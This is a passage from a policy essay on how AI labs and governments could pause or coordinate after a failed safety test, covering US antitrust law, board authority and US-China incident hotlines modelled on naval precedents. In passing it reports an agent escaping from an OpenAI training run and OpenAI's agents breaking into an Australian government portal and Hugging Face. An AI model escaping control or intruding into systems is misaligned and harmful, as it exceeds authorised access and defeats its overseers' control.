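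Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous, which is a good reason to keep such reports narrow. Lab E is less dangerous if it knows that Lab B has stopped selling, but it may be more dangerous if it learns that Lab B's next model is only a month ahead. A report should therefore cover what a lab has stopped and leave out how capable its models are. This distinction is hard to keep, because a rival that learns how long a training run has been paused can guess roughly when it will finish.

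### Reputation

Some audiences can reward a lab for keeping its word even if its rivals never do. Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

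He is describing his own company's strategy, so one should discount the story a little. thezvi suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give other labs a false idea of what matters to recruits. Still, the people who build these models are few, expensive and able to leave. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July about pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it. A chief executive who broke an agreement would have to explain it to staff who had signed that letter.

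*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have labs pause together when a model fails its evaluations. Its simplest version relies on public pressure alone, and such pressure has not held companies to every promise. Nine months after Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge, it raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News calls the largest stock-market listing in history. It might have raised more with the pledge intact, but no investor seems to have insisted on it.

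Reputation also works slowly and depends on what people can see. Lab E might lose a few good engineers by Christmas for selling through the weekend, but the customers it won would already be using its product. If its lawyers had a plausible reading of the agreement, many of its staff would believe it had done nothing wrong.

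## Permission to act together

Even if, by Saturday afternoon, all five labs want to stop selling and each believes the others do too, their lawyers may tell them not to agree to stop. A willing chief executive may lack permission, like a general whose government has forbidden the mission. A judge, a regulator or the company's own board can each withhold it. The tightest limits come from American competition law, because most of the leading labs are American.

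### Stopping alone and stopping by arrangement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Lab B can stop selling its model for any reason, because a company can't conspire with itself. But if Labs B and C agree to stop, they may have broken the law before either has done anything. Felstead quotes a Justice Department manual under which the agreement itself is the offence in a criminal case, and an unspoken understanding can be enough.

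Rivals may legally copy each other, though. If Lab C sees Lab B's model disappear on Saturday and withdraws its own because customers are asking questions, the two have behaved alike without agreeing to. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a complaint must allege more than parallel behaviour, so plaintiffs look for signs that the rivals had an understanding. Judges disagree about how many signs are enough.

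Consumers are suing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, accusing them of cutting memory chip production together. The companies replied that rivals in a small market naturally watch one another like hawks. On 14 November Judge Noël Wise, in northern California, answered that the allegations were closer to "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). She decided only that the suit could continue. In 2022 an appeal court threw out a similar claim against the same three companies over earlier cuts.

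If five labs withdrew their models within hours of a conference call, it would look a lot like collusion. The simultaneous notice, the roll call and the conditional pledges let each lab predict what the others will do, and a plaintiff's lawyer would use that as evidence. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and demanded that they impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it with one another, but each could see that the others had received the same demand. In 1939 the Supreme Court held that going along with the demand, knowing this, was enough to make a conspiracy.

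Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output, without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

An agreement to take models off the market looks like an agreement to cut output. Felstead notes that courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to such agreements, either because the arrangement was new to them or because the product couldn't exist without cooperation. College football teams, for example, must agree on the size of the field before they can play. The labs could argue that their weekend is new to the courts, but each lab can sell a model without cooperating with the others.

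Even under the rule of reason, the labs might not be able to use safety as a defence. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. The labs would have to argue that stopping together makes the market work better, perhaps because customers can't tell a properly tested model from one that passed a broken test.

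Only the Justice Department can prosecute, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring civil cases. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss. In the test-failure case, the five labs together earn about $214 million from the affected models in three days. If a court treated that sum as the customers' loss, the labs would owe about $643 million, and the customers could collect all of it from any one lab.

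### Four ways to pause together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that a lab should stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notify its rivals, who would stop work on similar models. The labs would investigate, take precautions and resume only when the models met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead considered how American law would treat the four versions of the scheme.

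| Version | What the labs do | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Little, as long as there is no express or implied agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to pause when a model fails | Considerable, because a court may apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure, whether its own or a rival's | Uncertain, with some chance of the rule of reason |
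| Pausing requirements | The labs obey a law or regulation | None for obeying it |

The specimen agreement for the test-failure case is a pausing agreement, since "each of us" promises the others to stop. Hiring an auditor would only partly hide this. If Lab A's failed test obliges Lab E to withdraw its model, the auditor's contracts have the same effect as a direct promise. Five labs that signed identical contracts, each knowing about the rest, would be in much the same position as the film distributors. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests that leave nobody any discretion would give the labs a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason.

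By that standard, two parts of the specimen look weak. It lets a second lab confirm the failure, so a competitor decides when Lab E must stop selling. It also applies the stricter reading of any disputed word, which allows any lab to pull its rivals' products for 72 hours. Having an outside panel confirm the failure and settle disputed words by a fixed procedure would be safer in court, but it would take some hours longer on Saturday because the panel needs access to the models.

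The promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it has a similar problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help, and the two would then have an agreement that reduces the number of competitors.

### The September lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the labs' leaders publicly called for a slower pace, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, often still called xAI). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow down, and that this makes the subscriptions worth less.

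The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down by itself. They accuse the companies of trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports, and trace the coordination to the July letter that employees of several labs signed. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

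SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to send its users' claims to private arbitration. The plaintiffs urged the judge on 27 October to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had denied the request to separate. As of early December, no ruling had been reported on whether the public statements could amount to an agreement.

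The companies' best defence may be that their endorsements were vague. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay, but they disagreed about what "pacing" was, which makes it hard to prove an agreement among them. Rivals could have relied more on a definite rule, such as the specimen, but the plaintiffs could also have used it as evidence. Even if the suit fails, it may affect the test-failure weekend, because Lab C's lawyer will remember that a handful of supportive posts led to months of litigation.

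The labs also face a suit for going too fast. On 12 November four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The groups rely on California's unfair competition law and say the companies endanger public health. If they won, all five would stop under a court order, so stopping together would not make them a cartel.

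### Whether the labs need an exemption

Amodei suggested in his September essay that the government mediate the labs' talks, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the labs could begin without waiting for an exemption. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

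An article on the legal site Mondaq collects the views of two current and two former heads of antitrust enforcement on antitrust exemptions for AI labs. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He suspects that the big labs want rules that keep smaller competitors out. Lina Khan, his predecessor under President Biden, argued that existing law already covers dangerous or defective products and contains no exemption for AI. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought the existing framework was sufficient and invited any lab with a concern to meet with the division. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, said legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

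Most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Evan Miller, a lawyer in private practice, thinks existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than one would gather from the debate over a waiver (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

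Officials this far apart politically seldom agree about competition law, so the labs should probably believe them that safety research is legal. But they were mostly defending cooperation such as sharing information about threats, and none is reported to have said that five competitors may withdraw their products together. Kanter's assurance covers "legitimate" collaboration, and on Saturday afternoon Lab C's lawyer won't know whether a joint withdrawal is legitimate.

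### What the 2014 statement covers

Woodward mentioned a precedent he might build on. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement for companies that wanted to warn one another about computer attacks but feared that talking to competitors was illegal. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as the signature of a piece of malicious software or a way to block it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That information did not include prices, costs, customers, output or business plans.

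The failed safety test resembles a software flaw in that Lab A can describe the behaviour the test missed, send the other labs a procedure for reproducing it and suggest a fix, all without mentioning its business. But a company that learns of a software flaw can install the repair and keep selling, while the labs may have no repair by Monday. If Lab A asked what the others planned to do, they would be discussing whether to sell, when to release the next model and how long to stop training, which are decisions about output. The agencies did not have to consider such a case in 2014, because a bank could block a virus without its rivals closing their branches.

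In 2015 Congress went further and exempted the exchange of cyber threat information from the antitrust laws. Felstead favours a similar exemption for AI, which the Law Reform Institute has drafted. It would protect companies that provide or exchange "information or assistance" about a frontier model risk in order to prevent, investigate or mitigate it. That wording would cover Lab A's warning, but a judge could reasonably decide that a promise to stop selling is neither information nor assistance.

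An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, helps the labs investigate. If Labs B and C sign a contract to test models together, courts must judge their work under the rule of reason. If the labs also notify the government, they can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific safety finding, last a limited time and are open to review.

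The agencies could also revive their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Those guidelines offered a "safety zone" to partners with no more than 20 percent of a market, or to joint researchers who faced at least three independent rival efforts. Five leading labs acting together would not qualify under either test.

### Who inside a lab can say yes

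Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith and had no personal stake in it. A board that gave up $43 million to withdraw a suspect model for three days would have little reason to fear a shareholder lawsuit. Doing nothing could be riskier. In 2015 three people died of listeria linked to ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas company. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors because the board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety. A lab's directors who never asked about a failed safety test might face a similar lawsuit.

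This protection doesn't extend to knowingly breaking the law, even for a good reason. A board could therefore readily approve its own company's withdrawal but balk at the same withdrawal if the five labs had arranged it together.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people each company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. The directors decide how to balance these and may put safety ahead of profit for a weekend. Only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue them over that decision, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

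Anthropic's listing in November therefore changed who could complain. Tom's Guide had reported that the company might be worth about $1.4 trillion. At that value, a 2 percent stake would cost $28 billion, but the listing made such a suit possible for someone with $2 million in shares. These shareholders could claim that Anthropic had neglected either the public or them. The directors would probably win either way if they had taken advice and kept a record, though both are hard to do properly on a Saturday night. Trading in the shares resumes on Monday morning, before the 72 hours run out, and employees who know about the failure must not trade on it.

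OpenAI's directors have a clearer instruction. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. A safety committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company also gained the power to halt a model's release, even if the model met the company's own thresholds.

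A power to halt releases isn't automatically a power to stop everything else. Labs need to know who can do each of these things at three in the morning:

- **Stop a training run.** An engineer on duty can usually do this, and it is fairly cheap to undo. Training software saves copies of the model as it goes, so the lab mainly loses the time for which its chips stand idle. OpenAI stopped the run from which an agent escaped on Sunday 20 September, so somebody there evidently had the authority.
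- **Hold back a release.** The chief executive or a safety committee can normally postpone a launch, because customers don't yet depend on the model.
- **Withdraw a model on sale.** This can break contracts with customers, some of whom may run hospitals or banks, so the lawyers and the sales team will want a say, and the directors may too.
- **Stop using a model inside the lab.** The engineers who would have to switch it off may need it to do their work, including the work of repairing the test.

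The board committee that the White House accord requires doesn't settle this, because a group that meets to read audit reports is the wrong one to phone for an urgent decision. A board could instead decide in advance that either of two named executives may withdraw any model for up to 72 hours without asking anyone. The executives would act first and report afterwards, as Canada's generals eventually allowed their commanders in Afghanistan to do.

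### What an official can promise

Lab A's chief executive may hope that a friendly official will say on Saturday, "Go ahead, nobody will mind." American oil companies relied on something like that in the 1930s, when they bought up surplus petrol to keep the price from falling. When the government prosecuted them, they said that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved of it. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld their convictions and ruled that officials who "winked at" the scheme could not have made it legal.

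Even an official who has the authority can promise only what his own agency will do. The Justice Department will review a proposed arrangement and say in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the arrangement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither stops a state attorney general or a subscriber from suing, although a judge may find the reasoning persuasive. These reviews are also slow. During the Covid-19 pandemic the two agencies offered to answer urgent requests within seven days, which was fast for them but would still be too late for the labs. One of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors asked for prompt answers.

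The officials making these promises also change. The Antitrust Division's head left in February, and in July President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to succeed her, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A letter signed by Woodward would express his department's present intentions, which could change under a successor.

Ferguson's two roles create a different problem. He is a vice chair of the White House task force, and the agency he chairs is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Labs are supposed to report incidents to the task force, which is also studying how existing liability laws could hold them accountable for wrongdoing. If Lab A reports on Friday night that its safety test doesn't work, it will be telling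 one of the people who may later decide whether it misled its customers about safety. The federal government could agree beforehand not to use a lab's prompt report as evidence against it, but the task force can't promise this for the states.

American bills with mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems have yet to become law, according to Tam's *United States*. The division of powers causes just as much difficulty abroad. European competition officials can act against a concerted practice or an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement, according to a discussion of pricing software in Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office supervises the safety of models, but a separate department of the Commission handles competition, and national competition authorities can bring their own cases. In Britain, the AI Security Institute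 can advise a lab to withdraw a model, but it can't speak for the Competition and Markets Authority.

Governments can give competitors real permission to act together when they prepare it. In March 2020 British ministers announced that they would suspend part of competition law so that supermarkets could coordinate opening hours and share information about stocks, and the formal order followed about a week later. The Defense Production Act, an American law from the Korean War, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for medical supplies in 2020, but the agreement took effect only in August, five months after the president declared an emergency. To use the Act for AI, officials would also have to find that the danger threatened national defence,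 which is easier to argue for a model that attacks computer networks than for one that gives bad medical advice.

### Sorting the weekend's steps

In the test-failure case, the labs' lawyers could sort the possible steps under American law roughly as follows.

| Step | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab checks its own models and decides alone whether to stop | Lawful now | There is no agreement |
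| Lab A sends the others the technical details of the failure | Very probably lawful now | It resembles the sharing that the agencies accepted in 2014 |
| Labs B and C reproduce the failure and build a new test under a written contract | Very probably lawful now | The law on joint research calls for the rule of reason |
| All five ask the government to order a stop | Lawful now | Competitors may lobby together |
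| An evaluator tells each lab that a rival has already stopped | Uncertain | It reports a fact, but it also helps the labs to act alike |
| Each lab tells the others whether it will stop | Uncertain, and risky | A court could infer an agreement from the exchange |
| Each lab promises an outside panel to stop when the panel reports a failure | Uncertain | Felstead's argument for the rule of reason is untested |
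| All five promise one another to stop releases and withdraw models by a deadline | Needs government action beforehand | It is a plain agreement to cut output |

On the one o'clock conference call, the panel can lawfully read out the notice and ask each duty officer to confirm having heard it. It is uncertain whether the panel could also ask who intends to stop, so a cautious lawyer would end the call after the confirmations and let each lab decide by itself.

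The labs would lose some assurance by this. In the earlier example, Lab B had to be 60 percent sure that all four rivals would stop, and a roll call alone can't give it that confidence. Public announcements could supply some of it. If Lab A withdraws its model at two o'clock and says so on its website, its customers learn something they need to know, and Lab B can read the announcement too. Announcing what a company has done is safer than announcing what it will do if its rivals do the same, which can look like an offer. But one lab would still have to go first, which each of them was afraid to do.

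The host government could remove much of this fear by reviewing the specimen agreement before any test fails and, if the law allows, sponsoring it as a voluntary agreement. The reviewed version would have the panel in place of the second lab and would omit the clause on stricter readings. Lab C's lawyer could then answer the question on Saturday by checking the file. The second government would have to do the same under its own competition law, since the American permission would be no defence in the EU or UK.

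## States that do not share a goal

American permission to pause would not apply in China, and no Chinese lab would be on the one o'clock call. In the test-failure case, China has signed no agreement with the five labs, and its own companies gain customers each day those labs stay off the market. Its officials have good reason to suspect that a request to stop is meant to help whoever makes it. The two states probably can't agree on a shared goal, but they can still try to avoid frightening each other.

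### What each arrangement asks

Deconfliction keeps parties from colliding by accident without requiring them to pursue a common goal. Coordination requires each party to change its plans to fit the other's. Cooperation requires both to work toward the same end and make sacrifices for it, even when one of them would do better by shirking.

| | What each party must do | Two rival navies | The test-failure case |
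|---|---|---|---|
| Deconfliction | Follow a few safety rules and explain conduct that could alarm the other | Keep clear of each other's ships | The host government explains why its labs' data centres have gone quiet |
| Coordination | Adjust its plans to the other's | Patrol against pirates on an agreed timetable | Both states have their labs check their models on the same weekend |
| Cooperation | Pay for a shared result | Escort each other's merchant ships | Both withdraw suspect models and build a new test together |

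Deconfliction requires little trust, because a party that breaks the rules also endangers its own ships or aircraft. Coordination and cooperation require more, because coordination reveals plans and cooperation creates the temptation that Lab E faces when its four rivals withdraw.

Rival states have sometimes done more than deconflict. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses of vaccine to the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which an American doctor ran. But neither country could gain an advantage over the other by vaccinating fewer people, whereas a country that keeps training AI models while its rival pauses may gain a large advantage, or believe that it will.

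### Incidents at sea, 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other around the world's oceans, and their captains sometimes steered at each other to see who would turn away first. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against two different Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union agreed to them in 1970.

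The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It required captains to follow the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions. A ship shadowing another had to stay far enough away not to risk hitting it. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots could not make mock attacks on the other side's ships or perform aerobatics over them.

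Captains who shared no language also needed to tell each other what they were about to do. The agreement called for more use of the international code of flag, light and sound signals, and the navies added their own signals for actions such as launching aircraft. Each side had to broadcast warnings of dangerous exercises on the high seas, as a rule three to five days ahead.

The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the Americans refused, and the two never agreed on any. Captains therefore had to use some judgment, as labs would under a broad purpose. But the navies had a way to settle what the agreement meant. Officers from both met every year to review the past year's incidents, often with photographs, and between meetings they complained through their naval attachés. Admirals could tell each other in private that a captain had behaved badly, without either government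 having to admit it in public.

American officials estimated that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. The counts depend on what captains chose to report, and relations between the two countries were improving anyway, so the agreement can't explain the whole fall. Its survival is more impressive, because the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The 1985 review ran into trouble when Washington cut the social programme to protest a Soviet sentry's killing of an American officer in East Germany, but the agreement survived.

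In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones off Crimea. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covered the high seas, so its rules did not apply in these waters, which Moscow regarded as its own and the Americans claimed a right to pass through. The two governments signed a common interpretation of the law on passage the following year.

Navies also had an advantage that AI regulators lack. An admiral who promised that his ships would keep clear could order them to.

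### The telephone line over Syria, 2015

Russia began bombing in Syria on 30 September 2015. The Americans, who had been leading an air campaign there for a year, got about an hour's notice from a Russian general who came to their embassy in Baghdad. On 20 October the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety. They kept the text secret at Moscow's request, but the Pentagon described the main points. Pilots were to fly professionally and use agreed radio frequencies, a telephone line would link officers on the ground, and a working group would deal with problems. The two sides would not exchange intelligence or targets.

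A phone line connected the American air operations centre in Qatar to the Russian air base at Hmeimim in Syria. Officers used it every day, and by 2017 the Americans reported ten or more calls on busy days. Each side said roughly where it meant to fly so that the other could stay away.

A working telephone line between the American-led coalition and Russia did not always stop mistaken attacks in Syria. On 17 September 2016 coalition aircraft attacked troops fighting for the Syrian government near Deir ez-Zor, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. The coalition had told the Russians about the attack beforehand but gave the wrong location. A Russian officer rang to report the mistake, found that his usual American contact was away from the phone, and waited for him instead of telling whoever had answered. The American investigation found that he waited 27 minutes, during which the coalition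 carried out 15 of its 37 strikes.

In February 2018 a force that included Russian mercenaries advanced on an American position near the Euphrates. American officers called their Russian counterparts on the deconfliction line and were told that the force was not Russian. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers, probably scores. The Russian officer at Hmeimim either didn't know what the mercenaries were doing or wouldn't admit it. The usefulness of a line between governments is limited by what each government knows about the people it might have to answer for.

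Russia announced that it was suspending the memorandum in April 2017, after the Americans fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base. The Americans had used the hotline to warn the Russians stationed there. The two countries' top generals agreed in May to restore the arrangement fully. Russia announced another suspension in June, after an American pilot shot down a Syrian aircraft, but officers went on using the hotline. Announcing a suspension was an easy way for Moscow to protest, and its air force evidently wanted to keep the hotline.

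The American and Russian governments wanted opposite outcomes in the war in Syria, but their crews never fought each other in the air there. Russian jets did damage an American drone with flares in 2023.

### Two texts of one agreement

Talks on AI between the United States and China achieved little before 2026. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap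 for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Officials held the first session in New York in September, as part of trade talks led by the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Both governments published the results after Xi visited Washington later that month.

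*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", to meet next "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing's text did not use it.

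The different names probably do no harm. The bigger problem is that neither passage defines "incident", a word both texts use, because a stolen model, a break-in by a runaway agent and a market crash caused by trading software would require very different telephone calls.

The two governments also seem to want different things from talking. In the earlier dialogue, China treated AI as one pillar of the wider relationship, much like climate talks, while the American side wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. If Beijing still sees it that way, it could break off AI talks over a dispute about something else. In August 2022 it broke off climate talks and cancelled several military ones because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the American House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

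### What each side thinks of slowing down

Amodei argued in his September essay that regulating frontier AI would require cooperation between Washington and Beijing, but he also argued for stopping China from becoming the dominant AI power. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called his warnings "fearmongering" designed to give the United States an advantage. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" designed to help China. Each government suspected that a slowdown would help the other, and could find support for that suspicion in Amodei's essay.

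Beijing's tone has since softened, but its position on pacing hasn't visibly changed. In Washington, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly guard against the misuse of AI. At their next meeting, on 19 November, he called for AI that "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. A government can meet that aim without slowing the training of new models.

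Bessent took a similar position for the American side. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let each side learn how the other tests advanced models before release. The direct channel would let them alert each other to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. In the table's terms, Bessent was describing deconfliction with a little coordination on testing.

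### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese use of advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

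The next day in Washington, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody explained what the guardrails would contain, when they would appear or how they would apply. That same week, Trump had also said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

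Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The White House and Beijing left this out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work. The agreement goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a general can comply by simply approving a machine's recommendation, and the other side cannot tell whether he thought about it first. In the same interview, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

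The US-China dialogue on AI was due to resume on 27 November, still as part of the trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. As of 4 December it was not publicly clear whether the session had taken place or whether a telephone line had been set up. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

Putting AI under the trade talks gave the dialogue senior backers who already meet regularly. It also tied the dialogue to the most contentious part of the relationship, where the current truce expires on 10 January 2027. The navies' agreement lasted partly because admirals ran it and it did not involve grain or tariffs.

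### What would make the line work

An agreed definition of an incident would tell a duty officer whether to call the other side. Experts tend to suggest long lists of incidents, but in the dangerous cases one side might mistake an accident for an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, Canberra had little reason to suspect that Washington was behind it. If the portal had been Chinese, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, it is unclear how Washington or Beijing could have assured the other that no deliberate attack was under way. His remark appears in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing has the same worry about AI-enabled break-ins between powers that already distrust each other.

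An incident could be any event in which an AI system from one country enters the other's computers without permission, or in which one side's emergency measures could look hostile to the other. This definition is narrower than most lists of incidents. It leaves out model theft, because a government that has lost a model to the other side's spies won't report the theft to that side on a safety line. It also leaves out near misses that affect nobody abroad. That will disappoint people who hoped the channel would teach both countries about safety, but they can use the dialogue for that.

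Each end of the line also needs a named officer, a deputy and the authority to pass a message on. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks before, but nobody had told the radar crews. Bessent and He Lifeng can give the line political weight, but neither should be the one to answer the phone. The two officers should do the same kind of job, to avoid repeating Geneva's mistake.

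The case for practice calls is stronger between China and the United States than it was between Washington and Moscow. The Americans and Soviets tested the hotline they opened in 1963 around the clock, taking alternate hours and sending texts that included passages from literature. China and the United States have lines too, but China has left them unanswered. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan, and for hours the American ambassador couldn't get a Chinese official to take his call. In February 2023, after the Americans shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused a call from the US defence secretary. Weekly practice calls would make silence during a crisis harder to pass off as routine. They wouldn't make anyone answer, because Chinese officials may stay silent on purpose while their leaders decide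 what to say.

The hardest requirement is for each government to know what its own labs' agents are doing. Washington can't explain the actions of an American lab's agents unless the lab tells it, and most existing reporting duties were written for other emergencies. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese ministry instead, and Beijing had asked on the first day whether this was an American operation, an honest American officer could have said only that the government hadn't ordered it. That answer would still be worth giving, but a careful listener would have reason to doubt it, because Russian officers disowned the mercenaries in Syria.

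A government could also use the line to lie, by breaking into the other side's networks and calling the break-in an accident. To support a claim of accident, the caller can name an hour by which the agent will stop and then send the addresses it was using. If the break-in is still going on two days later, the claim is probably false.

### Does a warning give too much away?

Skeptics say that warning an adversary reveals your weaknesses. If Washington tells Beijing that a standard safety test has failed, Chinese intelligence learns that a class of American models may misbehave in ways their makers can't detect, perhaps on important servers. It may also learn something about capability, since a test tends to fail on models that can do something new. Beijing could also use the weekend to catch up.

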